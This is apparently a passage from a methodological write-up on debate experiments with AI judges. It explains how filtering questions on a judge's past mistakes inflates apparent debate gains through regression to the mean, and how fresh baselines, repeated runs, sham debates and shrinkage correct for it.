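For each question, let p be A's solve probability and q be B's. Over all the original questions, p has mean m and q has mean n. A's failure filter keeps a question with probability 1 − p, and B then has probability q of answering it correctly without a debate. B's expected accuracy on the retained questions is therefore

E[(1 − p)q] / E[1 − p].

The top of this fraction is n − E[pq]. The average of pq equals mn plus the covariance of p and q, written Cov(p, q), which is the average of (p − m)(q − n). The covariance is positive when the questions that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. Substituting and dividing by 1 − m gives

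B's expected baseline = n − Cov(p, q)/(1 − m).

If A and B are the same judge, then n = m and the covariance is the variance v, which gives the one-judge formula again. If the covariance is zero, A's mistakes don't predict which questions B finds hard, so B does as well on the retained questions as on the full set.

Suppose that in the running example B's solve probabilities for the three groups are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3.

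| A's solve probability | B's solve probability | Retained after A's mistakes | B right without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 180 | 54 |
| All | | 400 | 172 |

B scores 62% on the original 1,000 questions and 43% on the 400 that A got wrong. The covariance is 0.076, so the formula also gives 0.62 − 0.076/0.4 = 0.43.

A team that compared B's score after a useless debate with A's recorded 0% would report a gain of 43 points. The same mistake produced a gain of 34 points when A was the only judge. The false gain is larger with B because B can answer some of the questions that A usually gets wrong. If the team instead used B's 62% on the full set as the baseline, a useless debate would seem to lower accuracy by 19 points.

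The correct baseline is the 43%, and B's first no-debate answers to the retained questions already serve as a fresh baseline.

### When the judges share their luck

Filtering with judge A and evaluating with judge B works only if A's luck on a question is unrelated to B's. In that case, a wrong answer from A may mean the question is hard, but B's chance of answering it correctly is still q, both in the baseline and after a useless debate.

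Suppose instead that both judges pick the first option whenever they are unsure, and that the team shows them the options in the same order. The right answer comes first in half of the 400 coin-toss questions. A gets those right, so the filter keeps the other 200. B gets all 200 wrong instead of half, and its baseline falls from 43% to 18%. If the debate prompt lists the answers in a new random order, B's score returns to 43% even if the debate is useless. This 25-point gain is an artifact, even though the team used separate judges and measured B's baseline.

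Models do share habits like this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families choose the better of two chatbot replies. All nine leaned towards the reply labelled A, although the prompt warned against this. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested 24 models on 500 four-option questions, moving the options through every position. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in the models' right and wrong answers was tied to the letter of the correct answer, not the content of the question. Much of this pattern came from one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time when the options were in their original order.

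A shared random seed, which fixes the random numbers a program uses to choose among possible tokens, can also link errors. Ali found no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when each answer had its own seed, but links appeared when all the questions in a run shared a seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Reusing a seed or a set of examples for both judges could similarly link the judges' errors, especially if they are versions of one model.

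It isn't always obvious when two judges are closely related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. If the evaluating judge, B, is really a copy of the filtering judge, A, it may repeat A's mistakes, and the full regression artifact returns.

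The grading program can also make two judges appear to fail the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, had to regrade a large set of answers because a program that looked for the first letter of each reply had misjudged the accuracy of wordy models, in one case by 26 points. Such a program could mark two wordy judges wrong on the same questions even when their answers were right.

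The team can fix this by drawing the option order, the seed and any worked examples separately for every answer in the filtering run, the baseline and the debates. Alternatively, it can show both orders every time, as Khan and colleagues did when AI models judged their debates. To check for shared luck, the team can have B answer the retained questions once in the order A saw and once in a new random order. In the example above, B would score 18% in A's order and 43% in the new one.

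### How often different models make the same mistakes

Researchers usually measure this as the correlation between two models' results, counting each answer as right or wrong. If both judges have average accuracy m and their results have correlation r, the covariance of the results is r × m(1 − m). Dividing by 1 − m, as before, gives B an expected baseline of

m(1 − r).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same algebra to separate the mistakes two models would share by coincidence from those they share because their errors are correlated.

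The table applies the formula to correlations from three 2026 studies, assuming both judges would score 60% on the full set. Chen tested 15 recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kohli asked nine models how two sentences were logically related. Gorbett and colleagues used 15 open-weight models. For this comparison, they read each model's verdict on a false claim from its internal activations instead of its written answer.

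| Study and task | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | B's baseline, same family | B's baseline, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 | 28% | 32% |
| Chen, harder questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 36% | 37% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 | 34% | 37% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 | 38% | 44% |

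Filtering on another model's mistakes would therefore lower B's accuracy from 60% to between 28% and 44%. The judge in the running example, whose correlation with itself is 0.43, fell to 34% accuracy on questions it had previously got wrong. So one model's mistakes can predict which questions another model will find hard about as well as the mistakes of a judge that guesses a lot predict which questions it will find hard itself.

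Choosing a filtering model from a different company makes little difference. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models shared more wrong answers even after controlling for developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

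These correlations reflect both shared difficulty, which a filter is meant to find, and shared luck. Luck from the order of the options is probably a small part of Kohli's figure, because the average correlation was 0.39 with the original labels and 0.40 with their order reversed. Rewording the prompt and raising the temperature hardly changed it either. Asking the models to reason first raised it to 0.46.

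The correlations could be much lower in a debate experiment that hides a text from the judge. If the judge is guessing on every question, another judge's mistakes can't show which questions are harder for it.

### Choosing the filtering judge

If A is too unlike B, the filter keeps many questions that B can already answer. If A is very similar to B, the retained questions are harder for B, but the two judges are also more likely to be lucky or unlucky on the same questions. Factors other than similarity also matter, as the running example shows.

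| Rule for keeping a question | Questions retained | B's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer from a judge whose difficulties are unrelated to B's | 400 | 62% |
| Wrong answer from B | 380 | 47% |
| Wrong answer from A | 400 | 43% |
| Two wrong answers out of two from A | 263 | 38% |

Filtering on A's mistakes leaves a set of questions that is harder for B than filtering on B's own mistakes does. A and B agree about which groups of questions are hard, but A's solve probabilities differ more between groups, so a single wrong answer from A is better evidence that a question is hard than one from B. The best filtering judge agrees with B about difficulty and rarely guesses.

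In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models in turn to filter easy questions out of four language tests. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations and dropped the questions that the classifiers usually got right. Stronger filtering models generally left questions that were harder for all the models. On one test, where guessing would score about 33%, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it.

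Scores fell furthest for models built on the same base model as the filter, so part of the difficulty was specific to that base model. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. Researchers who compare several debate judges on one filtered set could have the same problem, because the set may be unfairly hard for the judges most like A. The filters also kept a disproportionate number of questions whose answers human annotators disagreed on.

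A team that wants a less similar filter can look for one without an answer key. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' replies compressed together than apart. After allowing for length and the characters used, pairs whose replies had less in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The average correlation was a modest −0.22 after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning, so this measure might help a team shortlist filters but can't replace measuring B's baseline.

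The debater is usually a poor filter, because keeping only the questions it gets wrong removes many questions where it has information the judge lacks. Arcadia Alignment's looser cut-off for its debater causes the same problem to a lesser degree.

### People filtering for models, and models for people

Human mistakes are a weak guide to what a model will find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared students' results on exam questions with those of 21 models. The correlation between human and model difficulty was 0.13 for medical licensing questions, about 0.3 for two sets of reading questions and 0.39 for school mathematics. Of the third of the medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were solved by more than 90% of the models. Keeping only the questions that medical students failed would leave most of these models little room to improve.

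Difficulty for humans and models' miss rates are also only loosely related in word puzzles. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports correlations from 0.28 to 0.42 on the New York Times Spelling Bee.

QuALITY's hurried readers are a human filter of this kind. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, AI judges without a debate scored near chance on the questions those readers missed. This is probably because the judges couldn't see the story, not because they and the readers found the same questions hard.

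The reverse, filtering with models and evaluating with people, may work somewhat better on ordinary exams. Li and colleagues found that, of the questions students found easiest, at most 1.3% were answered incorrectly by a majority of the models, so a filter based on the models' mistakes would rarely keep a question that was very easy for people. The effect of the filter is less predictable for specialist questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used a filter of this kind, and its questions cover dozens of subjects. Some may be routine for a specialist, while most other people could only guess, so the human baseline would depend heavily on who the judges were.

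One group of people can also filter questions for another group, but their mistakes may overlap less than those of two models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These correlations are based on the sizes of errors in probability forecasts, so they don't fit the formula for right and wrong answers. But they suggest that a human filter selects less strongly for questions other people get wrong than a model filter does for other models.

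### When the task changes after filtering

B's baseline also has to use the same task as the debate. Suppose a judge faces 1,000 questions with four options, knows the answer to 400 and guesses on the rest. It guesses right on 150, so the filter keeps the 450 it guessed wrong. If the team then holds debates between the right answer and one wrong answer, the judge will get about half of them right even if the debates are useless. A fresh baseline with four options would be 25%, so the team would credit the debates with the 25-point difference. This part of the rise comes from the easier task, not regression to the mean, but it looks the same in the results.

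The rise is smaller if the team keeps a tempting wrong answer. Suppose a judge picks the right answer 25% of the time and one particular wrong answer 37.5% of the time, which is half of its mistakes. If its relative preference between those two stays the same when the other options are removed, it will be right 25/62.5 = 40% of the time, not 50%.

Khan and colleagues kept the wrong answers that human annotators had picked out as tempting, but these should tempt models too. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk's *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) tested models of various sizes on 3,202 four-option questions. Roughly 49% to 59% of the models' mistakes matched the students' most common mistake, compared with 33% by chance. For their human experiments, Khan and colleagues also checked each pair of answers by hand and removed questions that made no sense with only two answers, such as those where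 one answer was "all of the above".

A team could instead keep the wrong answer that judge A chose. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both missed a four-option question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, so A's choice would often mislead B too. But A will have chosen some wrong answers by chance, and those questions may be easy for B once the more plausible wrong answers are removed.

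Switching from written answers to multiple choice can change the difficulty even more. When Chen asked models graduate-level science questions without options, every model failed on 12.7% of them, a larger share than in the multiple-choice version. A judge that cannot produce the right answer may still recognise it, and a judge that guesses between two options has a 50% chance of being right. If a team filters on written answers and then holds two-sided debates, it should measure B's baseline with the same two answers that the debaters will defend.

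## How much of a reported gain could selection explain?

Readers of a published debate experiment usually can't ask the judge the questions again. If the paper gives no fresh baseline, they have to estimate how much of the gain would have appeared without a debate. That estimate can be very rough or fairly precise, depending on what the researchers measured and published.

The debate that helped on hard questions and hurt on easy ones is a good test case because its true effect is known. The judge's score on the 400 retained questions rose from 0% in the filtering run to 47.75% after debate. Selection accounted for 34.25 points of that rise, and the other 13.5 were the effect of the debate.

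### With only the judge's average accuracy

Suppose the paper reports that the judge got 60% of the original questions right without debate and 47.75% of the retained ones right after debate. The artifact is m − v/(1 − m), where m is the 60% and v is the variation in difficulty, which the reader doesn't know. The artifact could therefore be anything from 0 to 60 points. The real gain on the retained questions could be anywhere from −12.25 points, which would mean debate made the judge worse, to 47.75 points, which would mean it corrected nearly half of the judge's firm mistakes.

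This range is wide, but it can still show that selection doesn't explain all of a gain. If the judge had scored 75% after debate, selection could explain at most 60 points of the gain, and at least 15 would have to come from something else (ignoring sampling error).

Debate researchers often look for questions with a tempting wrong answer, so the judge will often do worse than guessing on some of them. Assuming that this never happens could make the range too narrow. With two options, every p would be at least 0.5, and the artifact would lie between 50 and 60 points. In the running example it is only 34.25 points, because the judge is usually wrong on 200 of the questions.

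The limits of 0 and m apply only if the same judge filtered the questions and decided the debates, with the same answer options. With judges A and B from the previous section, who average 60% and 62%, B's baseline on A's mistakes could be anything from 5% to 100%. If questions hard for A are no easier than average for B, the upper limit falls to 62%.

Another approach is to work out what must be true for the gain to be real. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, did this for public rankings of AI models. A company may privately test many versions of a model and submit the best, and outsiders don't know how many it tried or how similar they were. For each assumed level of similarity, Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden versions the company could have tested before selection alone could explain its published lead.

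The gain expected from selection alone is m(1 − r), where m is the judge's accuracy on the full set of questions without debate and r is the correlation between its results on two attempts at the same question. The value of r is unknown, but a reader can assume one and subtract m(1 − r) from the reported gain to work out the real gain.

| Assumed correlation | Selection artifact | Real gain on the retained questions |
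|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −12.25 |
| 0.2 | 48 | −0.25 |
| 0.43 (running example) | 34.25 | 13.5 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 35.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 47.75 |

Debate helped on these questions if the correlation is above about 0.20 (1 − 47.75/60). This threshold is more useful than the range alone because a reader may have some idea of how consistent the judge is.

However, borrowing a correlation from another experiment is risky. In one family of models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two tests, but 0.46 for the average of the two test scores, the kind of score the ranking used. The smaller test had less than a tenth of the questions but caused about 91% of the random variation in that average. A debate judge will also look very consistent across a mixture of easy and hard datasets, because it gets most of the easy questions right and most of the hard ones wrong.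 Using the correlation from that mixture for a filter on the hard dataset alone would underestimate the artifact.

### Asking the judge twice

A second no-debate run on the original questions removes most of this guesswork. Since changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong balance on average, half of the disagreements between the two runs should be changes from wrong to right. If d is the share of questions on which the runs disagree, then

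artifact = (d/2)/(1 − m).

In the running example, the two runs disagree on 27.4% of questions. Half of that, 13.7%, divided by the 40% failure rate gives 34.25%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.9 points, the same as for the cross-fitted baseline, which uses the same information. Repeating only 200 randomly chosen questions would require a fifth as many repeat judgments but give a standard error of about 4 points.

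Papers sometimes report the necessary disagreement rate for other reasons. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models on Australian clinical policy, ran one model twice in the same way and got matching results in 276 of 284 cases, a disagreement rate of 2.8%. For a judge with that rate and an accuracy of 80%, the artifact would be about 7 points. At 95% accuracy it would be 28 points, because the same few changes from wrong to right would make up a larger share of the retained questions. The 2.8% estimate rests on only eight disagreements, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 5.5%, which at 80% accuracy means an artifact of 4 to 14 points.

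The formula counts two runs as disagreeing only when one was right and the other wrong. If a paper also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, the estimate will be too high.

The method's main weakness is that comparing two identical runs doesn't capture changes that a different prompt would cause. In *AusClinBench*, the ten models' consistency ranged from 67% to 93% when the question was reworded, compared with 97.2% for the identical runs, although the rewording test had only 15 items. A team can include this variation by rewording the prompt for its second run. If the new wording changes the judge's overall accuracy, the number of answers that change from wrong to right will no longer equal the number that change from right to wrong, so the team should count only the wrong-to-right changes instead of halving the total.

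Two runs are also not enough for stricter filters, such as keeping only questions the judge got wrong three times out of three. Two runs can be used to estimate the mean and variance of p, but the expected score after three failures also depends on the third and fourth moments of p. Estimating that score without a model of difficulty takes four runs.

### Measuring the artifact with a sham debate

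A sham debate on the retained questions also captures the effect of changing the prompt, which rerunning the judge with the same prompt does not. The judge's score after the sham debate estimates the score the judge would get after a real debate with worthless arguments.

The team should ideally collect a fresh baseline too, because comparing the three scores shows where a gain came from. Suppose the judge in the test case scored 34.25% on the fresh baseline, 39% after a sham debate and 47.75% after a real one. The change in format would account for 4.75 points of the gain and the arguments for 8.75. The team would still need to run the sham debate on the full set to check whether the format made the judge more accurate in general.

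*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), which studies a different kind of help, shows how much such a control can matter. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempted a problem, asked ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, and revised its work after a much stronger model, Claude Opus, answered them. The researchers measured success on problems Haiku had at first got wrong, so its starting score was zero by design, as it is after a failure filter.

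They also ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions. The table shows the share of problems Haiku then got right, among those it had failed and Opus had solved.

| Test | Problems | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
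| GPQA (science) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

On every test, the control improved at least three-quarters as much as Haiku did with Opus's help. The help seems to have fixed between 7% and 72% of the failures when measured from zero, but compared with the control, its effect ranges from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 9.

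Rinberg and colleagues attribute the control's improvement to Haiku refining its own work. Some of it is probably regression to the mean, since Haiku would have solved some of these problems just by starting again. A fresh baseline, in which Haiku makes a plain second attempt, would separate the two effects. Haiku's answers to its own questions may also contain useful reasoning, so the control isn't a true sham. It still shows how much Opus's knowledge added, which was what the researchers most wanted to know.

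### Making the filter stricter

A team with several no-debate answers per question can plot the debate score against the number of wrong answers required to keep a question. This needs no extra debates, because every question the judge got wrong all five times is also among those it got wrong the first time. The team can hold debates once on the full retained set, then rescore smaller and smaller subsets.

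The next table does this for three debates in the running example. One does not help the judge. Another, the test case, helps most on the hardest questions. The third helps only on the coin-toss questions, where it raises the judge's chance of being right from 0.5 to 0.8.

| Failures required | Useless debate | Helps most on the hardest questions | Helps only on coin-toss questions |
|---|---|---|---|
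| 1 | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| 2 | 26% | 42% | 37% |
| 3 | 20% | 38% | 28% |
| 5 | 14% | 33% | 17% |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 10% |

All three scores fall as the filter gets stricter, so a falling debate score doesn't show that the debate is useless or that its real effect is shrinking. In the test case, the debate score falls from 48% to 30% while the gain over a fresh baseline grows from 13.5 to 20 points.

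The plot is more informative where the line levels off. A judge that has failed a question ten times in a row is unlikely to get it right by luck, so a debate score of 30% at that point is hard to explain by selection, unless the new prompt changes the judge's answers. A score near 10% shows only that debate doesn't help with the judge's most consistent mistakes. It can still help with others, as in the last column, where debate adds 15 points after a single failure. If the fresh baseline is plotted on the same graph, the gap between the two lines is the real gain. Strict filters also leave few questions, about 70 after ten failures in this example, and those left are more likely to have wrong answer keys.

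### Starting from the judge's right answers

The artifact can also be estimated from the questions that a failure filter throws away. In the running example, the judge loses about 137 of its 600 right answers at a second attempt, a fall of 22.8 points. About as many answers change from wrong to right, so

artifact = fall × m/(1 − m) = 22.8 × 0.6/0.4 = 34.25 points.

This estimate is useful when a paper reports how often a model keeps its right answers but not how often it corrects its wrong ones. It assumes the judge's overall accuracy is the same on both attempts. If the second prompt is easier, fewer right answers will be lost and the estimate will understate the artifact.

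The number of attempts also matters. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) defines "retention" as the share of initially correct questions that a model answers correctly at every later presentation, up to the eighth. For the judge in the running example, retention would fall to 77% at the second presentation and 44% by the eighth, even though its accuracy would stay at 60% each time. The formula should use only the figure for the second presentation.

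If the team also holds debates on the questions the judge got right, the fall in accuracy on those questions can include harm from debate as well as luck. In the test case, debate turns 191 wrong answers right and 151 right answers wrong. The difference of 40 is an overall improvement of 4 points across all 1,000 questions. Treating all 151 losses as luck would give an artifact of 37.75 points and a real gain of 10 points on the retained questions, instead of 13.5. That gain is too low because some of the losses came from harm that debate did on easy questions.

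### Modelling how difficult the questions are

With several answers per question, a team can estimate each question's p and average the estimates over the retained set. Raw scores on those questions tend to be too low, because the questions were selected partly on wrong answers that occurred by chance. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves each score towards the overall average, and moves it further when the score is based on fewer answers.

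With a beta distribution, the estimate for a question with s right answers out of k is (a + s)/(a + b + k). With the values of a and b fitted to the running example, a question with two right answers out of eight has an estimate of 30% instead of its raw 25%, and one with none has an estimate of about 9%.

Statisticians have argued about whether an estimate like this still needs correcting after selection. A. P. Dawid pointed out in 1994 that a Bayesian estimate already accounts for all the data, so it shouldn't matter whether someone picked the case in advance or because its result stood out. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, examined estimates that use only the selected case's own result. In one of their examples, ten treatments have true effects that are partly shared, and the best result is 3.25. Simple shrinkage reduces this to 0.65, but the correct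 estimate, given that it was the best of ten, is 0.40.

An ordinary failure filter avoids this difficulty because it keeps or drops each question based only on the judge's answers to that question. A rule such as "keep the hardest-looking question about each story" would not avoid it, and the team would then also have to use the judge's answers to the other questions about the story.

Shrinkage also depends on a realistic model of how difficulty varies, and the best way to check the model is to predict new results. Hu and Tang did this for their self-rewriting instructions, in nine settings and with selection sets of 8 to 256 questions. A model of the noise predicted about how much of the winning version's advantage remained on other questions. A debate team could predict its fresh baseline from the earlier answers, then check the prediction by measuring the baseline on a hundred or so retained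 questions.

### The case of the harder ImageNet

The closest measured precedent comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. Models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one, which is evidence against the explanation that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test.

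The team had tried to make the two sets equally difficult. It asked online workers which photographs matched a given label, and called the share who selected a photograph its selection frequency. Photographs that few people select tend to be confusing or mislabelled, and classifiers do worse on them. The team then chose new photographs from Flickr with selection frequencies that matched those of the originals.

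Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, noticed that these frequencies were noisy, because most came from only about ten workers per photograph. The Flickr pool contained many poor photographs, so a high frequency there was more likely to be due to luck than a high frequency among the originals, which had already passed a quality check. Matching the recorded frequencies therefore left the new set with worse photographs. The judge's mistakes on retained questions are misleading for the same reason, except that they can reflect bad luck rather than good.

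In a simplified model, the problem shrinks slowly as the number of workers grows. Suppose the true frequencies follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β in the pool, and α + 1 and β in the originals. After matching on the scores of n workers, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new set has the intended quality, and the rest is no better than the unfiltered pool. If α and β are both 2, then even with ten workers about 29% of the new set is effectively unfiltered.

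Engstrom and colleagues measured the real frequencies by showing both sets to new workers, 40 per photograph. Recht and colleagues had recorded averages of 71% for the old photographs and 73% for the new ones. The new measurements were 85.2% and 80.7%, so the new set went from 2 points ahead to 4.5 points behind. Both averages rose, probably because the second study screened and paid its workers better, but the workers didn't know which set a photograph came from.

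They then used three methods to estimate how much of the classifiers' average 11.7-point drop in accuracy would have remained if the new set had truly matched the old one.

The simplest correction was to reweight the new photographs so that their newly measured frequencies had the same distribution as those of the old ones. This reduced the drop to 5.7 points, but some of the original bias remained because an average over 40 workers is still a little noisy.

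The jackknife, a standard statistical method, removes more of the bias by leaving out one worker at a time and recalculating. The change in the result between 40 workers and 39 can be used to estimate roughly what the result would be with an unlimited number. The corrected estimate is n times the result with n workers, minus (n − 1) times the average result with n − 1 workers. This correction lowered the drop to 4.6 points. The method assumes that the bias is proportional to 1/n, but here the bias seemed to shrink slightly more slowly, so the jackknife probably corrected too little.

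Finally, they modelled the true frequencies directly, using a mixture of three beta distributions for each set and a smooth curve for how a classifier's accuracy depends on the true frequency. This left a drop of 3.6 ± 1.5 points. By this estimate, noise in the selection scores explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

Unlike a single beta distribution, the same kind of mixture could describe a debate judge that guesses on some questions and reliably answers others correctly. Engstrom and colleagues point out, however, that k separate measurements per item are enough to estimate only k summary figures of the true distribution, however many items there are. A mixture of three beta distributions has eight adjustable numbers, so a debate team would want at least eight answers per question.

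They also looked for the effect in the annotations that Recht and colleagues had collected, to check that the new workers hadn't caused it. When they repeated the matching with five workers per photograph instead of ten, the accuracy gap was 14% rather than 12%. This comparison resembles a strictness plot, and the gap was still shrinking at ten workers. They also used five workers to select photographs and the remaining workers to check the result. The selected photographs scored 2 to 3 points lower with the second group, much as the retained questions' scores change on a fresh baseline.

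The 8.1-point figure still depends on the model. Some workers select more photographs than others regardless of what the photographs show. The analysis does not account for this difference, which may hide further bias. The old photographs had also passed two rounds of checking by people with slightly different standards, while the new ones had passed one.

Other evidence suggests that selection isn't the full explanation. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, trained five people to label photographs from both sets and counted any label that fitted as correct. Each person's accuracy on the two sets differed by less than one point, while classifiers still scored 5 to 8 points lower on the new set. The new photographs are therefore not much harder for a careful person with a 400-page labelling guide. But this doesn't refute the selection explanation,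 because lucky scores could have let in photographs that trained people can recognise and classifiers can't. Shankar and colleagues didn't adjust for selection frequency, so their 5 to 8 points can't be compared directly with the remaining 3.6.

Later researchers have mostly worked around the problem. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) used the original matched set for its main results on this test. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) mentions the difficulty with noisy selection frequencies but says its argument doesn't depend on any particular cut-off.

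### Attaching uncertainty to the estimate

All of these estimates have sampling error, and the simplest way to measure it is to resample the questions. The team draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and includes every answer to each one. It then reapplies the failure filter, recalculates the debate score, the artifact and the difference between them, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval. The team can do this only if it has kept the no-debate answers to the dropped questions.

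Resampling has to keep all the answers to a question together because a hard question affects several scores at once. Zhang and colleagues do this when they compare systems, giving each question the same random weight in all of them. Questions about the same story should also stay together. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* resamples whole groups of questions from the same source 2,000 times, with all models and presentations included. Resampling the questions one by one would make the interval too narrow if the judge tends to find the questions about a story all easy or all hard.

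Resampling measures random error but doesn't remove bias. If the team in the test case resampled its naive gain of 47.75 points, it would get a narrow interval of roughly 43 to 53 that excludes the true gain of 13.5. With one fresh no-debate answer and one debate answer per retained question, the interval would be about 7 to 20. Average accuracy alone only limits the gain to between −12.25 and 47.75. A larger sample would not narrow that range, so the team should report all of it, widened a little at both ends for sampling error.

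### What papers should report

A few numbers would let readers do the simplest calculations:

- how many questions the team started with and how many it kept;
- the exact filtering rule, including which judge's answers it used and how many attempts each question got;
- the judge's no-debate accuracy on the original set, with the same answer options as in the debates;
- the judge's debate score on the retained questions, and its fresh baseline or sham score if there is one;
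- for any repeated no-debate run, how many answers went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

The last item takes one line in a paper and replaces a 60-point range with an estimate accurate to a few points.

Publishing the judge's answers to every question, including the dropped ones, would be better still. Each row of data should give the question, its source text, the judge, the prompt version, the order of the options, the answer, and whether the team used that answer for filtering. Other researchers could then apply a stricter filter, fit their own model of difficulty, or resample by story.

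Both reanalyses described here relied on such data. Engstrom and colleagues could test their explanation on the 2019 replication's annotations because they had the individual responses for each photograph. Yang and Chen used a public table of 395 models' results on 28,659 questions to check 394 claims that one model was better than the next in a ranking. They found that 391 of the claims lacked statistical support even before allowing for hidden selection. They couldn't confirm that their correction applied to any of the claims, because no company had published a complete record of the versions it tried. If researchers running a debate experiment delete their filtering run, readers will be missing a similar record.
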